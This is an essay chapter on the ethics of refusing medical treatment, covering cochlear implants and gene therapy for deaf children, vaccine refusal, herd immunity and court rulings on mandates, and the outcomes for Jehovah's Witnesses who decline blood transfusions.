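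Prejudice probably does not explain all of this inability. Deaf people are rare in most places, and a shopkeeper who might meet one deaf customer a year has an innocent reason for not learning to sign. Savulescu and Kahane would count the resulting isolation as part of what makes the customer disabled, but Barnes could say that many minorities face similar disadvantages. Deafness also has disadvantages that would remain even if everyone signed, such as not hearing a car approach from behind. Sparrow replies that deafness is an advantage in very noisy places, and that whom we call disabled depends on which environment we choose to consider. That is true, but people spend more of their lives near roads than in places that noisy.

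Critics of Barnes ask why it would be wrong to deafen a hearing baby if deafness is a mere difference. She can answer that it is wrong to interfere so drastically with someone who has not consented, whether the change is to deafness or to hearing. But an implant also interferes drastically with a baby who has not consented, so parents who choose one need some reason to think that hearing will make the child's life better, and not merely different.

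### Why many disabled people report good lives

The obvious way to learn about a disabled person's quality of life is to ask her. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent called their quality of life good or excellent. That is lower than the usual 80 per cent or more among people without disabilities, but much higher than most outsiders would guess.

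One explanation is that outsiders misjudge life with a disability. In 1994, Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency care workers to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people with such an injury said they were. The survivors who agreed to take part may have been happier than the rest, but this could hardly explain so large a gap. Outsiders probably imagine the first weeks after an injury and forget that disabled people, like them, spend most of the day on work, family and television.

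Another explanation is that these people have adaptive preferences, meaning that they have adjusted their wants to their limited options. The political theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. On this view, a paralysed man's contentment shows only that he has learned to expect less. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of low expectations by giving 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood at random moments for a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, who had greatly underestimated how patients would feel. So the patients had not simply learned to rate a poor life highly. But almost all of them would have been glad of a working kidney, so people can be content and still have much to gain from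 treatment.

Large surveys that follow the same people over time are less encouraging. Richard Lucas found in 2007, using German and British data, that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and stayed lower for years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people recover about half of the initial drop after moderate disability and a third after severe disability. So outsiders exaggerate the loss, but people who become disabled as adults usually do end up less satisfied with their lives.

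These studies provide little evidence about people who were born deaf and so never experienced a loss. Johannes Fellinger and colleagues surveyed more than 200 members of the Austrian Deaf community in sign language in 2005. Respondents were as satisfied with their social relationships as the general population, but reported poorer physical and psychological quality of life and much more distress. This mix of answers suggests that their contentment with Deaf life was more than a habit of reporting that everything is fine. It doesn't show that deafness made them unhappy, since many would have grown up in schools that discouraged signing.

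Barnes objects that calling a preference adaptive just because it is a preference for a disabled life is circular, since it assumes that such a life is worse, which the preference was supposed to help decide. A fairer test is whether people keep the preference when they have a real alternative. Sparrow reports that a sizeable proportion of Deaf people would not want hearing even if they could have it, but most adults born deaf have never had that option, because an implant so late in life gives them little understanding of speech. When a good alternative appears, some people change their minds. The documentary *Sound and Fury* followed Deaf parents who decided against an implant for their daughter Heather but later chose implants for her and for another deaf child. Others have kept to their refusal for decades, and it would be presumptuous to assume that they are all like Elster's fox.

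### The Michigan case

In 2002 a lawyer asked a court in Grand Rapids, Michigan, to order cochlear implants for two deaf boys, aged three and four, against their mother's wishes. Their mother, Lee Larson, was also deaf, and she and her sons used American Sign Language at home. The local signing programme had no room, so the boys went to a school that taught only through speech, where they could not communicate with anyone. School officials suggested implants. Larson looked into them and decided to let her sons choose when they were older.

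Then Larson went out of town and left the boys with a friend, who apparently abused them. The court took temporary custody and placed them with foster parents who did not use sign language. Joseph Tevlin, the boys' appointed lawyer, petitioned for the surgery, arguing that implants work best in the first years of life. A prosecutor supported him and argued that Larson's refusal was medical neglect. A brief supporting Larson, published by Bridges4Kids (2002), pointed out that the court had become involved only because of conduct unrelated to the boys' deafness.

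Experts for the petition testified that the boys' brains would not develop fully without implants. Larson's side answered that a brain needs language, which sign language provides. Robert Hoffmeister, a specialist in Deaf studies, called the benefits for children born deaf "a roll of the dice". According to Hall (2002), in *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery*, Larson's lawyer, David Gersch, asked how the boys' mother was supposed to communicate with them if they came home speaking.

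After five days of testimony, Judge Kathleen Feeney refused to order the surgery. *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants* (McClellan, 2002) reported that she had "no doubt" that implants would be in the boys' best interest. But Michigan law let a court overrule a parent's medical decision only in an emergency, and this was not one. She also took into account that Larson would not take part in the training that implants require. She left open what she would do if Larson lost custody for good, and suggested moving the boys to a programme that taught sign language.

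That suggestion may have been the most useful part of the ruling. The boys were in real danger of growing up without enough language, at a school and in a foster home where nobody signed. But Douglas Diekema's harm threshold allows the state to overrule parents only when no option more acceptable to them would prevent the harm, and a signing school would have prevented much of it. The case for surgery would have been stronger if Larson had refused to give her sons any language they could use. As of 2011, Ouellette knew of no court that had overridden a parent's refusal of an implant.

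### Why most candidates have no implant

IFHOH, an international federation of hard-of-hearing people, estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of people in developed countries with severe to profound hearing loss in both ears get a cochlear implant. Most adults with such a loss grew up hearing and have never belonged to a signing community. Many of those without an implant never refused one. They do not know that they qualify, or their doctors treat their deafness as an ordinary part of ageing and never refer them.

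ASHA's *Cochlear Implants*, a guide from the American association for speech and hearing professionals, says that among people who might qualify, children receive implants at a higher rate than adults. If Deaf opposition were the main obstacle, one would expect the reverse, since that opposition has centred on children. Holcomb (2025), in *20Q*, reports that surgeons in the United States had implanted about 118,000 devices in adults and 65,000 in children by 2022.

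Cost also keeps willing families from getting implants. In February 2002, eight months before Feeney's ruling, another American judge ruled against the Kings, who had sued over insurance coverage for an implant they wanted for their daughter. The Los Angeles Times' *Parents Crusade for Girl's Right to Hear* quotes their lawyer as saying that federal law on employers' health plans made the case hard to win. Better insurance and more referrals would probably bring implants to far more people than overruling parents like Larson.

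### Gene therapy

Lane had given the Michigan court another reason to wait. He testified that research into restoring natural hearing was promising, and that surgery now would rule out such a therapy later. His warning proved partly correct. On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, Otarmeni, but not for any ear that has had an implant. Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'* explains that this is because implants damage the inner ear. Otarmeni is for people with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene, whose ears lack a protein needed to pass signals to the brain. It uses harmless viruses to carry working copies into the inner ear. But a boy who had waited for it since 2002 would have spent his whole childhood without hearing, and his deafness would probably have had a different cause, since OTOF accounts for only about 50 deaf newborns a year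 in the United States.

The results for those children are impressive. In the trial behind the approval, 16 of 20 participants heard better within six months, and one more improved within a year. Some could hear whispers. The American Academy of Audiology's *A New Era in Hearing Care* reports that 42 per cent reached normal hearing thresholds. The FDA reviewed the application in 61 days, but the follow-up is still short, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA approves 1st gene therapy for genetic hearing loss* notes that continued approval may depend on long-term outcomes.

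A hospital in Wisconsin said in August that it was the first in the country to give the treatment outside a trial, according to WMPL's *Children’s Wisconsin delivers first FDA-approved gene therapy for genetic hearing loss* (2026). By then the French company Sensorion had dropped its own OTOF therapy and turned to deafness involving another gene, GJB2, as Jensen (2026) reports in *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*. French regulators have approved a trial of the GJB2 therapy, and The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for treating the first patients. GJB2 causes far more deafness than OTOF, so many more families will face the choice if the therapy works.

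Deaf organisations had expected this. The Limping Chicken's *BDA and Rose Ayling-Ellis respond to gene therapy ‘cure’* (2024) reported that the British Deaf Association rejected talk of a cure when newspapers announced that a British toddler had gained hearing in the trial that later led to Otarmeni's approval. The day after the American approval, scholars at Gallaudet University, which teaches Deaf students in sign language, acknowledged that some Deaf people would welcome the therapy and others would grieve, and asked that people decide freely and with full information. AG Bell, an American organisation that promotes spoken language for deaf children, had been excited by early trial results, according to Bertrand's *The Buzz Around Gene Therapy*.

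Two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf, in *Standing Our Ground* (2026), took a harder line than it had on implants in 2000. It "firmly opposes" using gene therapy to alter hearing status, compares the targeting of deafness to eugenics, and wants the money spent on access and education. It also demands that Deaf people define their own futures, which is hard to reconcile with its blanket opposition, because a deaf adult who understands the therapy and wants it is also defining her own future.

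For babies, the therapy removes one of the better objections to implants, that they leave a child stranded between the hearing and Deaf worlds. But it also makes the threat to the Deaf community worse, because a child who hears normally has less need of sign. Parents might hope to avoid the choice by letting their daughter decide at sixteen. Yilai Shu, who led a Chinese trial of a similar therapy, says in HealthDay's *Gene Cure For Inherited Deafness Effective, Long Lasting, Clinical Trial Finds* (2026) that hearing can return "even after years of deafness". But even if she could hear sounds at sixteen, learning to understand speech would be much harder than it would have been when she was small. She would at least have a full language while she waited if she had signed from birth, but she might have none if her parents had not signed to her.

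## When a refusal endangers other people

A boy who catches measles because his parents declined a vaccine can infect his classmates, and one of them may pass it to a baby sister who is too young to be vaccinated. Other people face no such risk when parents decline an implant for their deaf daughter or a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood. Mill's harm principle allows compulsion to prevent harm to others, so it protects vaccine refusal much less than these other refusals.

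Most people can protect themselves against measles by getting vaccinated, even if others refuse. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine are 97 per cent effective at preventing measles, according to CDC (2026). But doctors normally wait until a baby is about a year old before giving the first dose, and some patients' immune systems are too weak for vaccines to protect them. T.F., a 70-year-old in Florida with leukaemia, is vulnerable to viruses after a bone marrow transplant. WLRN's *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (2026) reports that T.F. has joined a petition to stop Florida from dropping some of its school vaccine requirements. Children whose own parents refuse to vaccinate them are also at risk, although they did not make that choice.

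### How many people have to be immune

Vaccination can protect people like T.F. indirectly, by leaving a virus with too few people to infect. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. To calculate how much vaccination this requires, they start from R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that people mix at random. One case then infects only R0 × (1 − p) others, because the rest of the people it would have infected are immune. If the result is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The threshold is the value of p at which the result is exactly 1:

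R0 × (1 − p) = 1, so p = 1 − 1/R0

Estimates of R0 for measles usually range from 12 to 18. If it is 15, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3 per cent. Since the vaccine protects only 97 per cent of those who get it, about 96 per cent (93.3 divided by 0.97) must be vaccinated. About four people in every hundred can therefore be unvaccinated, including babies and people who cannot be vaccinated for medical reasons. The CDC's slightly lower target of 95 per cent corresponds to an R0 of nearly 13.

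Small changes in vaccination coverage near the herd immunity threshold can greatly affect how fast measles spreads. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) cites CDC figures showing that coverage in American kindergartens fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. If a whole town had the earlier coverage and no immunity from past infections, each case would infect about 1.15 others. At the later coverage, each would infect about 1.56. Starting from one case, the fifth round of infection would produce about two new cases at the earlier coverage and nine at the later.

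However, people do not mix at random. If nineteen of twenty equally sized schools were fully vaccinated and the other not at all, average coverage would be 95 per cent, but measles would spread through the unvaccinated school almost as if the vaccine did not exist.

A parent may correctly point out that her own child makes almost no difference to a town's immunity. If nearly everyone else vaccinates, her child gets most of the protection without the vaccine's small risks, though this stops working once enough parents reason the same way. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compared refusing vaccines to firing a gun into the air in celebration. Each bullet will probably hit nobody, but the state may still ban the shooting. Critics can object that the shooter does something dangerous, whereas an unvaccinated child has merely been left as she was. That objection is fair against forcing a vaccine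 on a child who stays at home, but weaker against a rule about who may attend school, because attending school is something she does and one of the main ways she would infect others.

### Measles in 2025 and 2026

The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread continuously there. The CDC confirmed 285 cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. By 24 November 2026 it had confirmed 6,039 for the year, and 671 of those patients had been hospitalised, according to the Reuters report *US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality* (2026). A week earlier, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) had withdrawn the country's elimination status, along with Mexico's and Bolivia's. PAHO (2026) counted 14,891 cases and 29 deaths across the Americas in 2025, and 58,213 cases in 2026 by 13 November.

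Three people died of measles in the United States in 2025: two unvaccinated children in Texas and an unvaccinated adult in New Mexico, according to ABC News (2026). By the start of December 2026, the CDC had reported 12 deaths for that year, but the states' figures added up to at least 15. The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026) explains that the CDC had switched from the states' figures to national mortality data, which include a death only after officials verify that measles was the underlying cause.

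These numbers do not measure the harm refusers did to other people. In 96 per cent of the 2026 cases, the patient was unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, but that includes babies too young for the vaccine and people who never got round to it. Some of the people harmed clearly had no choice. One of the dead in Wisconsin was an infant who caught measles from the mother during pregnancy. Doctors do not give this vaccine to pregnant women, so a woman who is not already immune has to rely on the people around her not to infect her. In CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*, the former CDC official Daniel Jernigan warned parents of babies under a year old that their lives were "going to change".

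### Fines and closed school doors

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated unless they had done so in the past five years. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill. A court fined him $5, less than $200 in today's money. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan wrote that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, and that liberty does not free a person from every restraint needed for the safety of others.

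Harlan also said that judges could step in if health officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety required. Judges could also protect an adult whose health the vaccine would seriously damage, but Jacobson had not shown that he was such a person. The highest court in Massachusetts had already said that officials could not vaccinate him by force, and that the worst he faced was the $5 fine. In nearby Boston, police had held down homeless men while doctors vaccinated them, but the Supreme Court did not have to rule on that practice.

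*Zucht v. King* (1922) extended the ruling from an adult in an epidemic to a child in a city with no outbreak. San Antonio, Texas, required a vaccination certificate for school, and officials excluded Rosalyn Zucht from a public school and then a private one because she had none. Justice Brandeis, writing for a unanimous court, thought *Jacobson* had so clearly settled the state's power to require vaccination that her main challenge did not deserve a full hearing. Neither case decided whether people with religious objections must be exempt, since Jacobson and Zucht had not sought exemption on that ground. The Supreme Court did not apply the constitutional guarantee of religious freedom to the states until 1940.

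The European Court of Human Rights considered similar penalties in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Pavel Vavřička had refused to have his two teenage children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, and the authorities had fined him about €110. Nursery schools had turned away the children of the other families in the case. The Grand Chamber ruled against the families by 16 votes to 1. It accepted that compulsory vaccination interferes with private life, but thought families could reasonably share a very small risk to protect children who cannot have the vaccines. It also found the penalties moderate, because the authorities could not keep fining Vavřička and the excluded children could still go to primary school when they were old enough.

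Tetanus does not spread between people, so herd immunity could not justify requiring that vaccine. The judges said a state may still require it to protect the children themselves. That part of the ruling rests on the same concern for a child's own health that led Lord Braid to order a tetanus injection for the girl with the dog bite, and it would not justify a mandate for adults. The judges also limited their ruling to routine childhood vaccines against well-known diseases.

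None of these rulings approved vaccinating an adult by force. In the Czech case, the judges noted that nobody had vaccinated the children against their parents' wishes and that Czech law did not allow forced vaccination. English public health law lets a magistrate order an infectious person into isolation, but it bars ministers from making regulations that require anyone to accept treatment or a vaccine. Austria made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, with fines for those who refused, but the government suspended the law before collecting any and later repealed it. Courts have gone further with children. During a 1991 measles outbreak in Philadelphia, a judge ordered vaccinations for several children whose parents' churches rejected medicine.

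Keeping an unvaccinated child out of school removes much of the danger to others without touching her body, so it is hard to justify doing more. A fine, by contrast, reduces the danger only if the parents give in, and how free they are to refuse depends on the size of the fine.

### The Amish schools and the Supreme Court

New York fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 in 2022 for admitting children without the required vaccinations. The state had repealed its religious exemptions in 2019, after becoming the centre of the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. During the debate, legislators heard that health officials had traced 44 cases to one child with a religious exemption, and that 26 of those infected were students who also had exemptions.

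The schools and some of the parents sued. They said their faith ruled out vaccines and that learning in a group was vital to their children's spiritual development, so home schooling was not an acceptable alternative. They feared the fines would force the schools to close.

American states may burden religious practice with a neutral law that applies to everyone, as long as the law is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. The Amish argued that New York's school vaccination law did not apply to everyone, because it still exempted children for medical reasons. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). It pointed out that a medical exemption serves the law's aim of protecting health, covers a particular vaccine and must be renewed each year. The religious exemption had covered every vaccine for a child's whole time at school,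 and five times as many students had used it.

A child with a medical exemption is as infectious as one with a religious exemption if she catches measles. The court's argument is therefore strongest when applied to exempt children as a group. The Amish replied that their own group was tiny and lived in remote places, and that far more children across the state had medical exemptions. But nearly all Amish schoolchildren were unvaccinated, so one child with measles could infect almost everyone at an Amish school. Diseases such as measles and whooping cough had also recently spread in some Amish communities.

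The families had a second argument, which the Supreme Court had told the appeals judges to consider. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Court had let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it had sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their faith. It then set aside the appeals court's first ruling against the Amish and sent the case back. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

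On 30 June 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again. It said that *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* protected parents from schooling that undermines a child's religious development, and that a vaccine doesn't teach a child anything. The parents had argued that a vaccine is worse than a storybook because they can answer a book at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden. This may be a correct reading of *Mahmoud*, but it hardly explains why an injection should be easier to impose than a story. The federal appeals court for West Virginia gave a better reason in *Perry v. Marteney* (2026), pointing out that the children in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* had not endangered anyone.

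That reason seems less convincing on the facts of *Perry*. Physicians for Informed Consent (2026), a group that opposes vaccine mandates, says that the daughter in that case was attending a public school online when officials excluded her for missing two doses. A girl who learns from home cannot infect anyone in a classroom. Her vaccination might still protect people she meets elsewhere, but so might the vaccination of adults, which the law does not require.

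Both families have asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. The court has meanwhile refused emergency requests from two other parents. One came from a Catholic mother in New York in September, as Homeland Security News Wire's *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines* reports. The other came from James Childs, a father in Maine who is paying for remote lessons because his son cannot enrol in eighth grade, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted both requests. Refusing these requests did not decide the legal question, so the mandates stand for now, without a clear Supreme Court ruling that they may omit religious exemptions.

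### What the states are changing

Every American state requires some vaccines for school, and KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) finds that recent changes have generally made non-medical exemptions easier to get. *The States Where Parents Can't Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that only California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia generally refuse religious exemptions. West Virginia's governor has ordered officials to allow them, but in July the order was on hold while the state's highest court considered it, according to *West Virginia school vaccine requirements remain in effect as legal challenge continues* (Fields, 2026).

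Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, wants to end every vaccine mandate in the state. CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* (2026) reports that the measles requirement is set by statute and that no legislator filed a bill to repeal it in 2026. The health department can drop the requirements for four other vaccines on its own, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, and was about to do so in October when T.F. and others filed their petition. Ladapo acknowledged that some people are ill, but said this "cannot supersede the right of a parent" to decide what is best for a child. This doesn't answer T.F., who wants to avoid catching an infection from someone else's child and isn't asking to make decisions for that child. It would be a good answer to an official who claimed to know better than parents what their children need.

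### Whether mandates raise coverage

California stopped accepting personal and religious objections to school vaccines in 2016. In 2019, Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose vaccination coverage had followed a similar path before the change. They estimated that by 2017 the new law had raised California's measles vaccination coverage by about 3 percentage points. Medical exemptions also rose by about 0.4 percentage points, probably because some parents found doctors willing to sign for them, and the state later tightened the rules for these exemptions. The comparison helps to rule out a national trend, but California had also begun enforcing its older rules more strictly, which may explain part of the increase in coverage.

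The evidence from Europe is less rigorous because it mostly compares coverage before and after a change in the law. In 2017 Italy increased the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten. Nurseries had to turn away unvaccinated children, and parents of older ones faced fines. Measles coverage at age two rose from 87 per cent in 2016 to 93 per cent in 2018. But Italy also had a large measles outbreak in 2017, which would have persuaded some parents to vaccinate anyway.

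France increased the number of compulsory vaccines from three to eleven for children born from 2018 onwards. Daniel Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues used health insurance records to compare the first of these children with infants born a year earlier. The share who had received a first dose against meningitis C rose from about 39 to 76 per cent. Coverage also improved for the HPV vaccine, which remained voluntary for teenage girls, so publicity around the law probably contributed to the increase.

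An increase of several percentage points is large for measles because it can move a population across the herd immunity threshold. Many unvaccinated children have parents who were busy, missed an appointment or had mild doubts. A school deadline may be enough to get these parents to act, so the increase does not mean that the same number of determined refusers gave in.

Even a small obstacle to refusing can have some effect. In 2015 Michigan began requiring parents to attend an education session before they could get a vaccination waiver. CBS News' *Nearly 25,000 Michigan students skipped required vaccination shots last year* (2026) reports that the waiver rate dropped to 3.1 per cent that year and stayed below 4 per cent until 2021. It has since risen to 7.1 per cent. The epidemiologist Abram Wagner says that such rules often work only for a while, because parents learn how to get round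 them, though he also blames political changes since 2020.

### Other burdens on other people

Almost every refusal burdens someone else. A Jehovah's Witness who dies for lack of blood may leave small children behind. A man who refuses rehabilitation after a stroke may need his daughter to look after him for years, while taxpayers pay for his hospital stays. If any burden on others justified compulsion, Malette's right to refuse treatment would protect hardly anyone.

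Mill had already considered this objection. He thought society should not punish a man just for being drunk, but could punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, because the policeman had failed in a definite obligation to others. Parents also have definite obligations, and for a time American judges cited them as grounds for overriding refusals. In 1963 a federal judge in Washington authorised a transfusion for a 25-year-old Jehovah's Witness, partly because he thought she should not abandon her seven-month-old baby.

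Later judges mostly rejected this reasoning. In 1990 New York's highest court ruled that Denise Nicoleau, who had just given birth, had been entitled to refuse a blood transfusion, noting that the state does not forbid parents to take up dangerous activities merely because their children might become orphans. In 1993 Florida's Supreme Court ruled the same way for Patricia Dubreuil, a mother of four, because nobody had shown that her children would be left without care. The case is harder when a child really would have no one else. The state could still find the child a home, which would be a poor substitute for her mother but would not require restraining the mother to treat her.

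Courts have accepted the cost to taxpayers as a reason for some rules. In 1972 federal judges upheld a Massachusetts law requiring motorcycle helmets because the public pays to rescue and treat injured riders. A rider can take off the helmet after the journey, but the US Supreme Court once relied on a similar concern to allow a much worse and permanent intrusion. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) it let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had wrongly labelled feeble-minded, so that she would not have children who might burden the state. Justice Holmes cited *Jacobson* as his authority, but that case concerned a $5 fine for refusing a vaccine in an epidemic and gave him very little support. *Buck* shows how far the argument from public cost can be taken when it is used to justify interfering with a person's body. When a refusal costs only money, the state can usually recover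 it in other ways, as it does from smokers through tobacco taxes.

*McFall v. Shimp* (1978) is the most difficult case for anyone who thinks that harm to others is enough to justify overriding a refusal. Robert McFall, a Pennsylvania man with a fatal bone marrow disease, needed a transplant, and his cousin David Shimp was the only suitable donor the family had found. Shimp refused. The judge called the refusal morally indefensible but would not order him to donate, and McFall died soon afterwards. Shimp's refusal was far more likely to lead to a death than any one parent's refusal of a measles vaccine.

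The cases differ in where the danger comes from. McFall was already dying of a disease that Shimp had not given him, so Shimp withheld a rescue. An unvaccinated boy with measles brings the danger into the classroom. This explains why a school may exclude the boy although no court would make Shimp donate, but it does not justify vaccinating the boy's father by force. The father may never catch measles, and if he does, health officials can isolate him until he recovers.

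## How much suffering refusals leave, and what reduces it without force

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood before a routine operation usually comes to no harm, because most patients don't need any. A few bleed heavily and die. The harm from refusing therefore depends on how often people who refuse later need the treatment, and on what doctors can do for them without it.

### Surgery without blood

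Doctors measure anaemia by the amount of haemoglobin in the blood, and a healthy adult usually has between 12 and 17 grams per decilitre. *Mortality and morbidity in patients with very low postoperative Hb levels* (Carson, 2002) studied adults who refused red cell transfusions for religious reasons and had surgery between 1981 and 1994. Of 2,083 patients, 300 had 8 grams or less after the operation. None of those with 7.1 to 8 grams died within 30 days, but 9 per cent had a serious complication such as a heart attack or an infection. Of those with 4.1 to 5 grams, 34 per cent died.

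After Carson adjusted for age, heart disease and severity of illness, the odds of death were multiplied by 2.5 for each gram lost. Suppose one patient dies for every 50 who survive at 7 grams. If the same multiplier holds down to 4 grams, the odds rise by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 16. Sixteen patients then die for every 50 who survive, or about one in four.

We cannot tell from these figures how many of the patients a transfusion would have saved. Carson did not compare them with patients who accepted transfusions, and someone whose haemoglobin has dropped to 4 grams may have bled so much that she would die even with one. The group in which 34 per cent died was also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 53 per cent. Still, a transfusion can raise a dangerously low level within hours, so it would very likely have saved many of these people.

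*An Update on Mortality and Morbidity in Patients* (Shander, 2014) covers 293 similar patients who had surgery between 2003 and 2012 at a hospital that specialises in using less blood. About 8 per cent died. The risk of death again rose steeply as haemoglobin fell, but fewer patients reached the lowest levels than in Carson's study, possibly because doctors had become better at managing without transfusion.

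Much of that management is preventing blood loss. *Elective surgery without transfusion* found no deaths among patients who lost less than half a litre, even if they were anaemic beforehand. A surgeon can often keep the loss that low in a planned hernia repair, but has much less control over bleeding from a road accident or a difficult birth.

### Mothers who refuse blood

The best evidence on childbirth comes from the Netherlands. *Safe motherhood* (Zwart, 2009) includes a study by Van Wolfswinkel and colleagues of the maternal deaths reported to a national committee between 1983 and 2006. Six of the women who died were Jehovah's Witnesses. All six died of major haemorrhage, and refusing red cells contributed to each death.

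That was about 68 deaths per 100,000 births, six times the rate for Dutch mothers generally. Van Wolfswinkel and colleagues calculated that Witnesses were 130 times as likely as other women to die of haemorrhage. The ratio is so high partly because haemorrhage hardly ever kills a Dutch mother who accepts blood. A Witness's risk of dying was still only about 1 in 1,500 per birth. If Witnesses had died at the same rate as other mothers, one would have died in those 24 years instead of six.

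Nobody had counted births among Witnesses, so the researchers estimated about 8,850 from the number of members and the national birth rate. With only six deaths, chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain, between about 25 and 148 per 100,000. But even if Witnesses had three times as many births as estimated, they would still have died of haemorrhage more than 40 times as often as other women.

Besides the refusal of blood, reviewers found substandard care in three of the six cases. In two, doctors had not removed the womb, an operation that can stop bleeding when drugs and other measures fail. In the third, they had performed a caesarean on a woman whose condition was unstable. Another Witness survived with a haemoglobin of 2.4 grams after surgeons removed her womb. Van Wolfswinkel and colleagues recommended sending pregnant Witnesses to fewer hospitals, each with a plan for severe bleeding.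 That would have saved some of these women without overriding their refusals.

Severe bleeding that women survived also seemed about three times as common among Witnesses, but this comparison is less reliable. For most women, the study counted a haemorrhage as severe if they received at least four units of red cells. Witnesses generally refuse red cells, so the study had to identify their severe haemorrhages in other ways. Zwart also estimated that hospitals had failed to report about a third of severe haemorrhages.

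Green, Abelman and colleagues (2026), in *Poster Session 1*, reported an even higher ratio from seven hospitals in New York, where Witnesses died at 61 times the rate of women who accepted blood. That figure is based on one death among 373 Witnesses, and the true ratio could be as low as 7 or as high as 500. The study is more useful for showing who refuses blood. The hospitals asked every patient on admission, and about two-thirds of those who declined were not Jehovah's Witnesses. There were no deaths among those who were not Witnesses and declined.

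### Why Witness heart patients seem to do well

*Outcome of Patients Who Refuse Transfusion After Cardiac Surgery* (Pattakos, 2012) compared 322 Witnesses at the Cleveland Clinic, a leading American heart hospital, with similar patients who had received transfusions. Although heart surgery can cause heavy bleeding, the Witnesses did better at first. Only 0.3 per cent of them had a heart attack after surgery, against 2.8 per cent of the others, and fewer needed a second operation for bleeding. After a year, 95 per cent of the Witnesses were alive, compared with 89 per cent of the others, but after 20 years survival was almost the same.

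Surgeons give blood mainly to patients who bleed or become anaemic, so the comparison group contained many people whose operations had gone badly, while the Witnesses included people who would never have needed blood. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Witnesses were better off without blood, even though the two groups were similar before surgery.

Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 heart patients bleed heavily. Of those 400, 10 per cent die if they receive blood and 20 per cent die if they do not. Of the other 600, 1 per cent die either way. Among 1,000 Witnesses who refuse blood, 80 of those who bleed die, as do 6 of the others, for a death rate of 8.6 per cent. Among 1,000 patients who accept blood, the 400 who receive it have a death rate of 10 per cent. Comparing those two rates makes refusing blood look safer, although in this example it doubles the risk of death for anyone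 who bleeds heavily. The fair comparison is with all 1,000 patients who accept blood, of whom 4.6 per cent die.

Studying healthier patients can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. *Blood Transfusion and Increased Perioperative Risk in Coronary Artery Bypass Grafts* found that transfused patients died more often even when their risk before surgery was low. The bleeding that led to the transfusion could still explain the difference.

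Witnesses who have heart surgery may also be unusually good candidates for it. A surgeon might turn away an anaemic Witness but operate on an equally anaemic woman who accepts blood. If the Witness dies at home, the hospital's results will not include her death. According to *Coronary artery bypass grafting in Jehovah’s Witness patients*, some hospitals have delayed or refused surgery for Witnesses, and most of the good results come from selected patients or well-funded centres. Witnesses also have some healthier habits, since their religion forbids smoking. *Everyday Cardiac Surgery in Jehovah‘s Witnesses of Typically Advanced Age* found that smoking and high blood pressure were less common among 32 Witnesses than among other patients, though the differences could have been due to chance once the groups were matched.

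The Cleveland results show that a Jehovah's Witness whom a very good hospital accepts for heart surgery will probably do well without a blood transfusion. They give little reason to expect the same for a Witness who is bleeding after a car crash.

### Bloodless surgery and unnecessary transfusions

Surgeons had to work out how to operate on these patients without donated blood. Early heart-lung machines had to be filled with it before each operation, but the Texan surgeon Denton Cooley used a sugar solution instead. *Cardiovascular surgery in Jehovah's Witnesses* (1977) describes 542 heart and blood vessel operations by his team on Witnesses aged from one day to 89 years. About 9 per cent of the patients died within 30 days.

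Preparation for bloodless surgery begins weeks before the operation. A patient may take iron and erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce more red cells. During surgery, the team seals small blood vessels and gives drugs that reduce bleeding. Some Jehovah's Witnesses also accept a machine that collects their spilled blood, cleans it and returns it to them without breaking the connection to their circulation. Afterwards, nurses take fewer and smaller blood samples.

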